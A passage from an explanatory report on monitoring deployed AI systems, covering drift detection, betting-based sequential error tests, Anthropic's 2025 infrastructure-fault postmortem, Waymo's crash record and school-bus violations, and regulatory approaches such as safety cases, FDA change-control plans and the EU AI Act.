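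A change in the inputs is often the earliest sign of trouble. Suppose the maker of the clinic's door alarm receives 1,000 pictures a day, of which about 50 are dark. Random variation would rarely push the number of dark pictures above 70. If the number jumps to 400 because clinics have started opening at night, the maker can notice the change the same evening. Before anyone has checked the alarm's answers, the maker can then use its test results on dark and daylight pictures to predict that the error rate will rise from about 3 to 17 in 1,000.

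Many changes in the inputs are harmless, though. A company that tracks 200 properties of its inputs, each with a 1% daily false alarm rate, will get about two false alarms a day. Errors can also rise while the inputs look the same. For example, a model might forecast a city's electricity demand from the weather and the calendar. After the city's drivers buy electric cars, demand on a cold Tuesday evening is higher, but the model's inputs are the same as before. Monitoring the inputs can't reveal this kind of drift, because it changes how inputs relate to correct outputs.

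Outputs are available just as early, and some are obviously wrong, such as a negative demand forecast. A simple check on Cloudflare's bot scores could have shown within minutes that every request on the older proxy was getting a score of zero. Most changes in outputs are harder to interpret. If a hospital's sepsis alarm normally flags 18% of patients and suddenly flags 30%, the cause could be a fault or a bad flu season. The alarm could also keep flagging 18% while flagging the wrong patients.

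Only outcomes show directly whether the system was right, and they can be late, missing or misleading. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that an effective model should change the world around it, so some drift is a sign of success. For example, if a sepsis alarm leads doctors to treat flagged patients early and fewer of them develop sepsis, the alarm will seem wrong more often.

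### The cost of waiting for outcomes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and the company learns whether each one was right 30 days later. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the system makes 10 extra errors a day. By the time the first affected outcome arrives, it has made about

1,000 × 0.01 × 30 = 300

extra errors. A better statistical test of the outcomes can't reduce this number, because until then there are no affected outcomes to test.

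People can shorten the delay by checking a random sample of decisions, if the right answers can already be known. For example, a nurse can look at a picture to see whether the fridge door is ajar. A loan decision can't be checked this way because nobody knows yet whether the borrower will repay next year. Checking by hand is also expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human answers with many from a second model.

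Suppose the second model checks 10,000 pictures and marks the door model wrong on 2.4% of them. The second model and a nurse then both check another 200, and the second model marks 2% wrong while the nurse marks 3%. The second model underestimated the error rate by one percentage point on those 200, so the corrected estimate is 2.4% + 1% = 3.4%. If the second model is poor, the estimate is less precise but still right on average. Methods that use no human answers rely instead on assumptions about the quality of the model, which Zhang and colleagues point out are difficult to validate.

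### A test that can run every day

When outcomes arrive daily, a team can test for a rise in errors every day, but each further check adds to the risk of a false alarm, as in a staged release. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated 100 times on a growing set of data, has about a 37% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is certain eventually.

Timans and colleagues use a test that avoids this by treating evidence as winnings in a bet. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets repeatedly that the error rate is above a limit, ε. After each outcome, it multiplies the stake by

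1 + λ(z − ε)

Here z is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ sets the size of the bet. With ε at 2% and λ at 0.51, each error multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.9898. If the error rate really is 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 0.9898 = 1

so the monitor can't expect to gain. It raises the alarm if the stake ever reaches 20. Someone making bets with no expected gain has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often the company checks or how long the test runs. For a false alarm chance of δ, the stake has to reach 1/δ.

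If the error rate is 3%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 1,400 outcomes. In the example with 1,000 decisions a day, that takes less than a day and a half once the affected outcomes start to arrive. By then the system has made roughly 315 extra errors, 300 of them before the first affected outcome arrived. A system that makes only 20 decisions a day would need 70 days of outcomes after the 30-day wait.

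These figures assume that the stake is 1 when the affected outcomes begin. With a fixed bet, good results shrink the stake, so after a month at a 2% error rate, it would take about 26 days of outcomes at 3% to bring the stake back to 1. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by basing each bet on earlier outcomes and betting nothing while the estimated error rate is at or below the limit.

Simply tracking the average error rate caused too many false alarms in two of their experiments, one with unfamiliar images and one with satellite images newer than the training data. The betting test kept false alarms within the limit but took longer to detect real problems. A running average can also hide a recent change. This can happen with an earlier test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, described in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which compares the average error rate since release with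 the rate on the original data. If the error rate is 2% for 300 days and then jumps to 3%, the average takes about 33 days to reach 2.1%.

The betting test doesn't need independent cases, as the 3/p rule does, but the chance of an error must stay within the limit at every step, given everything that has already happened. Because the utility's bad hours cluster in heatwaves, the test may raise an alarm even though demand exceeds the forecast in only 1% of hours over the whole year.

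### Treating an audit as risk control

Vadlamani and colleagues propose using similar statistics for audits. An auditor would express each requirement as a measurable constraint, keep estimating the risk that the system is violating it, and call for action when that risk is too high. For the utility, the constraint could be that demand exceeds the high forecast in at most 1% of hours. If the true rate doubled to 2%, a betting test would typically need about 800 hours of data, or just over a month, to detect the change.

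Choosing the constraint is often the hard part. COMPAS is a tool used in American criminal courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, argued that it was unfair to Black defendants because its false positive rate differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, under which a score must mean the same thing for each group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that two audits of the same data can reach opposite conclusions. More data would have made both measurements more precise without settling which one should count.

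Vadlamani and colleagues' paper argues for a direction of research and doesn't test a complete monitoring system. It counts an audit as successful if the findings lead to an updated model that passes the audit, but a model adjusted until it passes may do well only on that audit.

### What practitioners say gets in the way

In March 2026 NIST published a report on monitoring, numbered NIST AI 800-4. For Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the evidence came from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

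- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service;
- human factors, or how people interact with the system and whether its outputs are clear and useful to them;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with laws, standards and other rules;
- large-scale impacts on people and society.

Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards and it was often unclear what to monitor or how. Suppliers also release new features so quickly that customers struggle to work out how to monitor them. Logs may be scattered across many machines, and delays between machines make it impossible to record what every agent in a large system is doing at any one moment.

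Human reviewers may also be unable to keep up. Reviewing 1,000 decisions at five minutes each takes 83 hours, or a full day's work for about 11 people. A second model can review far more, but people still have to check that model. Asking users for feedback is another option, but one participant said that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy.

Rao and colleagues record what practitioners find difficult, based on notes of participants' comments and excerpts from the papers. They don't measure how many faults monitoring catches or how soon. Their work is useful for planning a monitoring system, but a hospital or utility can't use it to estimate how much protection the system would provide.

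### Three faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in detail how monitoring detected problems too slowly. In August 2025, the company introduced three faults into the software that runs its Claude models for customers, though the models themselves hadn't changed.

From 5 August, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up questions usually went to the same server as the first request, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

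On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in the middle of English answers. At about the same time, engineers changed the code that chooses tokens and exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and models. It had stayed hidden behind an earlier workaround, which the engineers removed because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

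Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. It says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and that it relied too heavily on noisy results. A rough calculation shows how noise can hide a fault like the first one. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 10,000 test questions right, and a fault affects 0.8% of its answers, changing half of those from right to wrong. The score falls by 0.4 percentage points, about as much as it would typically vary by chance with a new sample of questions. If the fault affected 16% of answers, the score would fall by 8 points, which would be easy to see if the test questions reached the servers in the same way as customers' requests.

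Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic told customers in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and taken steps against each one.

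The company has since added a check for unexpected characters, which needs no known outcomes, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service. But in March and April 2026, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline in quality to three changes to the product. One change was meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days after releasing the change.

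In both years, users' reports helped the company find faults that its tests had missed. Users can judge whether an answer suits their own task, which stored tests often can't check. But they are most likely to complain about problems they can see, such as stray Thai characters, and may never report a wrong number that looks reasonable.

### Who can see a problem

The supplier of a model, the operator of the host system and an outside auditor each have only part of the information.

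| | Usually visible | Usually hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Changes to the model and servers, and patterns across many customers | What customers did with an answer, and whether it proved right |
| Operator | Its own inputs, decisions and eventual outcomes | Changes to the supplier's model and servers |
| Outside auditor | Answers to its own test questions, and any documents or logs that others share | Live inputs and outcomes, unless others share them |

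If an operator had sent 100 requests a day to Sonnet 4 in early August 2025, Anthropic's routing fault would have affected fewer than one of them a day on average. At the same rate, a supplier handling a million requests a day would have 8,000 affected requests a day to study, but it wouldn't know which answers later caused trouble.

According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers usually see only a system's inputs and outputs, auditors hired as trusted third parties get partial access, and regulators sometimes get full access. Even an auditor with good access learns little about later changes from a single audit, and a participant in the NIST workshops complained that third-party evaluations are often one-off.

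Sharing more information would help, but Rao and colleagues found that activity logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that companies want to protect trade secrets. A contract could still require the supplier to announce every change with its date and time, and the operator to report confirmed errors with the software version that produced them. An auditor could then match the two records without reading every conversation.

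### What has to happen after an alarm

Some participants in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was when a monitor found something unusual, or who was responsible for fixing it. An operator of an essential service needs to decide both the plan and who is responsible before the first alarm, including who may switch the system off at night.

Going back to an older version is often the quickest response, and it can make sense before anyone has found the cause. Anthropic removed its change to token selection from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault on that model. But an older version helps only if the newer one caused the problem. If drivers have bought electric cars, last year's forecasting model will probably be at least as wrong as this year's.

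In the example with a 30-day delay, outcomes from the faulty version keep arriving for a month after the company withdraws it. The company has to record which version made each decision, or it may conclude that the repair failed. It also has to deal with more than 31,000 decisions already made at the higher error rate, about 940 of them wrong. It knows the outcomes of only about the first 1,400, so it may have to review many of the others by hand.

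Manual operation can be a safe alternative if enough people are available and still know how to do the work. An operator may no longer employ the 11 reviewers needed for 1,000 five-minute decisions. With fewer staff, it could assign them the most dangerous decisions and postpone the rest. The utility has an easier option because it can return to its traditional reserve rule within minutes.

Other organisations using the same model also need to know about the fault, but Rao and colleagues found no agreed definition of an AI incident and no central place to report one. Each existing database uses its own criteria, and companies have little incentive to publicise their failures. An early report giving the version, the time and the symptoms would let others check their systems while the supplier looks for the cause.

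Some failures cause harm before any monitor can help. If a system's failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in a million, the betting test needs about 8 million outcomes to detect the change, which would take more than 21 years at 1,000 decisions a day. For a model that reads scans for early cancer, it might take two years to learn whether a reading was right. At 100 scans a day, a one-percentage-point rise in errors would mean 730 extra wrong readings before the first affected outcome was known, unless doctors reread a sample sooner. Other failures, such as the faulty trading at Knight Capital, happen too fast. When the first wrong command could black out a city, a run-time guard or a person with enough time to refuse the command has to stop it before it takes effect.

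## What have self-driving cars shown about testing in service?

A self-driving taxi can usually stop when something goes wrong, and most of its mistakes endanger only people nearby. This made it possible to test such cars among the public, and they are now the best-measured case of an AI system in real use. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver, but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates.

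### From simulation to five cities

Google began the project in 2009. The public could first ride without a driver in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. Atlanta followed. These dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers.

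Waymo used simulation for crashes too dangerous to stage. It rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with its software in place of one of the drivers. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. People had caused all of these crashes, so we can learn little from them about mistakes that only software would make.

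Waymo also ran cars with a person ready to take over, and kept doing so after driverless service began. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) identified 89 Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would typically have reported to the police, and 25 of them involved supervised cars.

Early data on driverless cars were limited. Waymo (2023) counted two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles. By the end of October 2023, its cars had driven 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, gives rates that imply about 3 crashes with injuries over that distance, compared with 20 for human drivers. The total reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026.

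| City | Million driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo says it approves each release based on a safety case, then uses the crash record to check that this process works. Under confidence bootstrapping, it would instead use the clean record to decide how fast to expand.

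### How to compare a robot with a city's drivers

The human figures in the table come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles, and only on surface streets because Waymo has driven too little on freeways for a comparison. To allow for where in each city its cars drive, Waymo's researchers weight the human crash rate in each district by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, just as daylight and dark pictures are weighted in the clinic's overall error rate.

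People don't report every crash, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records and raises the human rate to match. Without that adjustment, Waymo's estimate would be that its cars have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of the published 82%. The comparison can't account for the time of day because the mileage data are yearly averages, although driving late at night is more dangerous.

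Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the 1,024 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less common. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common, with about 3 instead of 58. Waymo counts a crash in this last group only when a police report confirms the injury, and marks it "unknown" until it gets the report. One more confirmed case would change the 95% to 93%.

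The clearest difference is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. Waymo also had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers, and 2 involving no other road user, compared with 72. It had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 for human drivers, a difference that could be due to chance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used the same eleven crash types at 56.7 million miles.

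Rear-end crashes fell least, from 169 to 88, probably because better software in a car can do only so much about the driver behind it. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars, counted across all companies, about eight times as often as the reverse. Abrupt braking by the driverless cars could also cause such crashes, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

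### What 271 million miles can't show

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a record without a death. At the national death rate they used, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have at most one death about a fifth of the time, so even a very low count would be weak evidence. The large drop in serious injuries and the absence of drunk driving make a lower death rate likely, but nobody has measured it.

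The record also combines every version of the software since driverless service began. Most of the miles are recent, and comparing Waymo's figures for December 2025 with those for June 2026 gives some idea of how the newest versions perform. In the four cities in both sets, the rate of injury crashes was about 0.6 per million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 0.7 before. In Los Angeles, though, crashes that set off an airbag went from 8 in 37.9 million miles to 11 in the next 29.2 million. The rate rose by nearly 80%, but chance alone would produce a rise that large about 15% of the time. Even a fleet this big doesn't quickly produce enough data to tell whether an update has made one kind of crash somewhat more common in one city.

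### Criticism and replies

The main independent check is the IIHS study of July 2026, which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places and years. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

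IIHS did its own analysis, but it had to rely on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. Companies file the reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, which designed the reporting system to find defects. Researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, then kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported, which were 22% of 736. IIHS's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the data system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

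Another reason for caution about the reports is that companies describe their own crashes. In Jang's preprint, the damage recorded on the form indicated in 26 cases that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model reading the descriptions classified only 7 that way. Some of the mismatches may be the model's errors, but a study based on the descriptions will still tend to reflect the company's view of who hit whom.

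Critics also object that many of Waymo's cars are empty, so there is nobody inside to hurt. Jang found nobody aboard in about half of driverless crashes, and calculated that this explained about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers in how often a crash injures someone. In that comparison, 28% of all driverless crashes caused an injury, but 44% did when someone was in the car. If the same ratio applied to Waymo's current record, filling every car would raise its injury rate from 0.67 to about 1.05 per million miles, still roughly 70% below the human rate. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is empty. The airbag point is a good answer, because crashes that set off airbags show about the same reduction as crashes that injure someone.

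Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says it is the right measure of how its service changes the roads as they are, and that nobody has mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a partial check, a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. So the age of the cars explains little of the gap, but it remains unclear how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver.

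### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do, and most of the fleet was running it by mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while children might still be crossing. Waymo wrote this account, which appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature had not caused this problem before the prediction method changed, so this is another fault that came from the combination of two components.

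Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo began installing a repair on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. In December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

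A fault this rare would have been hard to find before release. Waymo's safety chief has said that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the number was 3,000, the 12 citations over about seven weeks come to 1 in 1,750 encounters. By the 3/p rule, supporting a lower rate would take about 5,250 encounters without a violation. The fleet meets that many buses in two weeks, but a test track would need years. The true rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation.

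The repair didn't end the violations. Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, but Austin ISD, the city's school district, complained of five violations after that date in a letter in NHTSA's file. Some of those cars may not have had the repair yet. But Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, including one on 12 January. The district wanted the cars off the road at school hours. Waymo refused, saying its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

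The violation on 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, reports that the car stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. The software sent the right question, and the system failed because of the worker's answer. Waymo describes remote assistance as a normal part of its design and says an outside audit found that it follows industry best practice.

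On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. The November 2025 repair did not solve the problem by itself, and it is still unclear whether later changes have.

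None of these violations appears in the crash statistics, because no car hit anyone. Waymo also says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. That claim and the crash record could both be accurate even if the fleet keeps breaking a rule that protects children.

On 23 January 2026, near a school in Santa Monica, a girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked car and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6, while its model showed an attentive human driver hitting her at about 14 (statement quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). That comparison starts when the child comes into view. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car should have been driving more cautiously before then, given the school, the time of day and the other children nearby.

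### When the record leaves out what kind of failure it was

The violations in Austin had at least two causes, and the count of 24 doesn't separate them. Salako and Muhammad have calculated how far a lack of such detail can undermine a safety claim. They consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a miss).

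As long as the monitor never fails, it makes no difference whether the record distinguishes the two. After one failure it matters a great deal. Let p be the probability of a false alarm on each decision and q the probability of a miss. If the record shows one miss in n decisions, its probability is proportional to

q(1 − p − q)ⁿ⁻¹

If the record shows only "one failure", the first factor becomes p + q. Suppose the assessor's evidence for a good monitor limits only this total. A good monitor might then have a q of zero, with false alarms as its only failures. Such a monitor could never produce a miss, so in the worst case a single recorded miss removes all confidence that the monitor is good, and no amount of further clean driving restores it. An assessor who sees only "one failure" doesn't notice this possibility. She believes she is being cautious when she calculates that confidence will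 return after a modest number of clean decisions.

The assessor can avoid losing all confidence if she has evidence that every realistic monitor makes at least a few failures of each kind. Even then, she can greatly underestimate how much more testing she needs if she ignores the type of failure. In one example, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions. Taking the type of failure into account, she needs roughly 10 trillion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as she would think she needed if she ignored it.

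These are worst cases with extreme targets, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert decisions into miles or accidents. They also assume that someone has labelled each decision correctly, which is difficult when the monitor intervenes, because nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention. The practical advice is easy to follow. A company should record the type of each failure. If it can't, the assessor should repeat the calculation for every possible mix of types and use the lowest result.

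### What carries over to power, water and networks

Waymo runs about 3,000 cars with nearly the same software, so it collects evidence quickly and can update a few cars first. Some infrastructure offers the same advantage. A power company may control thousands of home batteries, and a mobile network has thousands of masts with the same equipment. Water treatment plants are a poorer match because they differ in source water, age and layout. A grid's control room lacks this advantage entirely. With one control room, supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of operation, or nearly three and a half years on one version. A hundred utilities running the same model could collect those hours in 13 days, but only if their grids were similar enough for the hours to be combined.

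Events also have to be frequent and easy to measure. Human drivers would have had about 1,000 injury crashes over Waymo's distance, so the comparison works for injuries but not yet for deaths. Networks meet these conditions best, since software can count dropped connections every second. Grids produce a forecasting error every hour and many small local outages. Water companies measure pressure and chlorine continuously, but illness from a contaminated supply may take days to notice and longer to trace. The most feared disasters are rare in all three. Small events are a reliable guide to them only if the causes are similar, and engineers can learn little from a tree falling on a line about how a control room would handle the collapse of a whole grid.

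Salako and Muhammad's method also counts separate decisions, which suits a guard that acts when needed. They note that time-based models better fit systems that run continuously, such as telecommunications. A utility therefore can't reuse the calculation for a car unchanged.

The third condition is a comparison with people doing the same job. IIHS could compare Waymo's 50 million miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. A utility can't do this because it has no second grid where people make the same decisions in the same weather. It can compare a new forecast with the old method every hour, which is probably the best substitute. For emergencies, it has only a handful of past cases, all different. On networks, ordinary software already makes many of the decisions, so the old software is a more useful benchmark than a person.

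The last condition is that harm stays local. It mostly does with cars, because even if all 3,067 have the same fault, each one can cause harm only when it meets a school bus. But one event can still affect many cars at once. According to Lung and Carlson (2026) in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic during a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. Tests of one car at a time would not have shown this effect on the city's traffic.

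On a grid or a network, the normal danger is that one fault will do widespread harm. Cloudflare's bad feature file reached machines across its network within minutes. A fault at a water plant stays within the pipes that the plant supplies, but those may serve a whole city.

When harm can spread like this, a good average can be misleading. Suppose a region has 1,000 small outages a year, each leaving 500 customers without power for an hour. An AI system that prevents a fifth of them avoids 100,000 customer-hours of lost power a year. Suppose it also raises the yearly chance of a regional blackout from 1% to 2%, and a blackout would leave 2 million customers without power for ten hours. The added risk amounts to an average of 200,000 customer-hours of lost power a year, twice what the system prevents. Yet the system would have about an 82% chance of getting through its first ten years without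 a blackout, and its record would then show only the reduction in small outages.

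## What should be required before AI runs essential services?

For decades, regulators have approved aircraft and nuclear power stations that no one could verify completely. They decide what evidence is good enough, who checks it and what must happen after a system changes. AI components make all these decisions harder, and most rules written for AI are voluntary or not yet in force.

### Safety cases

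A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the grid will be at least as reliable with the new reserve model as without it". The company breaks this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The utility that sets its reserve by forecast might offer a year of test results, a proof that the reserve never falls below 200 MW, and records of exercises in which operators had to spot false forecasts. Reviewers look for claims with no evidence and for evidence that supports less than the company says. For example, the proof doesn't show that 200 MW is enough.

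Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case, and the installation can't run until the regulator accepts it. Safety cases suit AI fairly well, because the operator can combine tests, proofs and operating records when none of them would be enough alone.

The weakness of a safety case is that the company chooses the evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. A safety case is therefore only as good as the reviewer's ability to find its flaws. Waymo also uses a safety case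 when it approves a release, but it reviews the case itself.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device often has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. That works badly for a model the maker wants to retrain every few months. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker can include a plan for future changes in its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

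The plan has to list the specific changes, explain how the maker will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes what the testing part should contain. The maker sets pass marks in advance, collects test data from several sites, and keeps that data separate from the training data. It also checks that an update meant to improve one measure doesn't make another worse, and states which results in service would make it go back to the old version.

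Every change has to stay within the device's intended use. The maker of a patient monitor could retrain its model to give fewer false alarms, but couldn't add a new kind of prediction. A tool that examines skin lesions could be extended to more phones with good enough cameras, but couldn't be offered directly to patients. A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals. This would help models like the sepsis alarm, which needed very different settings in different health systems.

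The guidance isn't binding, but a maker must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the maker departs from the plan, the FDA can treat the device as adulterated or misbranded, which is illegal. The FDA examines the plan, and the maker then tests each update under its own quality system. According to Healthcare Dive, the agency has authorised such plans through all three of its approval routes.

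Many devices reach the market because they are equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under a plan, Brown and Szewczyk explain, the FDA compares the new one with the version from before those changes. Otherwise, standards could slowly decline as makers kept comparing new devices with versions the agency had never examined.

A power regulator could copy much of this. It might let the utility retrain its reserve model every month, as long as each version passes separate tests for heatwaves and cold snaps. The plan couldn't cover unannounced changes by the supplier of a hosted language model, because tests can't be planned for a change nobody at the utility or regulator knows about.

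### Aviation rules in draft

Standards for aircraft software expect engineers to trace requirements to lines of code, which they can't do for a learned model. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the first proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not finished responding to them in September. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular parts of aviation, so the specifications are not yet binding.

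EASA can still certify individual products by setting special conditions. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said the agency might, in early 2026, approve a system for detecting other air traffic and then keep assessing the system's safety in service.

Companies also need a more detailed standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Slides from SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but EUROCAE has listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A standard like this is voluntary unless a regulator accepts it as a way to meet the rules.

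The draft's full title, given in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), describes it as a "process standard", which means much of the evidence will be about how a company developed its model. A careful process is worth requiring, but Littlewood and Strigini found that even a method that has succeeded every time so far is weak evidence that the next system will be extremely reliable. Hardly anyone has a long record of developing learned models for aircraft.

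### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and companies that break it face fines. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains that the Act treats AI as "high-risk" when it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The utility's reserve model might count as high-risk because a bad forecast could cause a power cut, but its maker could argue that it only predicts demand.

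The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and robustness, and design it so that trained people can oversee it. For infrastructure, the maker checks its own compliance. No outside body has to approve the system first, but national authorities can investigate later.

The Act has separate rules for real-world testing before release. The company sends the authority a plan, and in most countries it can start if it hears nothing within 30 days. The test can run for six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants have to consent, and the company has to be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Those conditions suit a tool that screens job applicants, but a utility can't ask every household for consent or reverse a power cut. A test from April to September would also end before winter.

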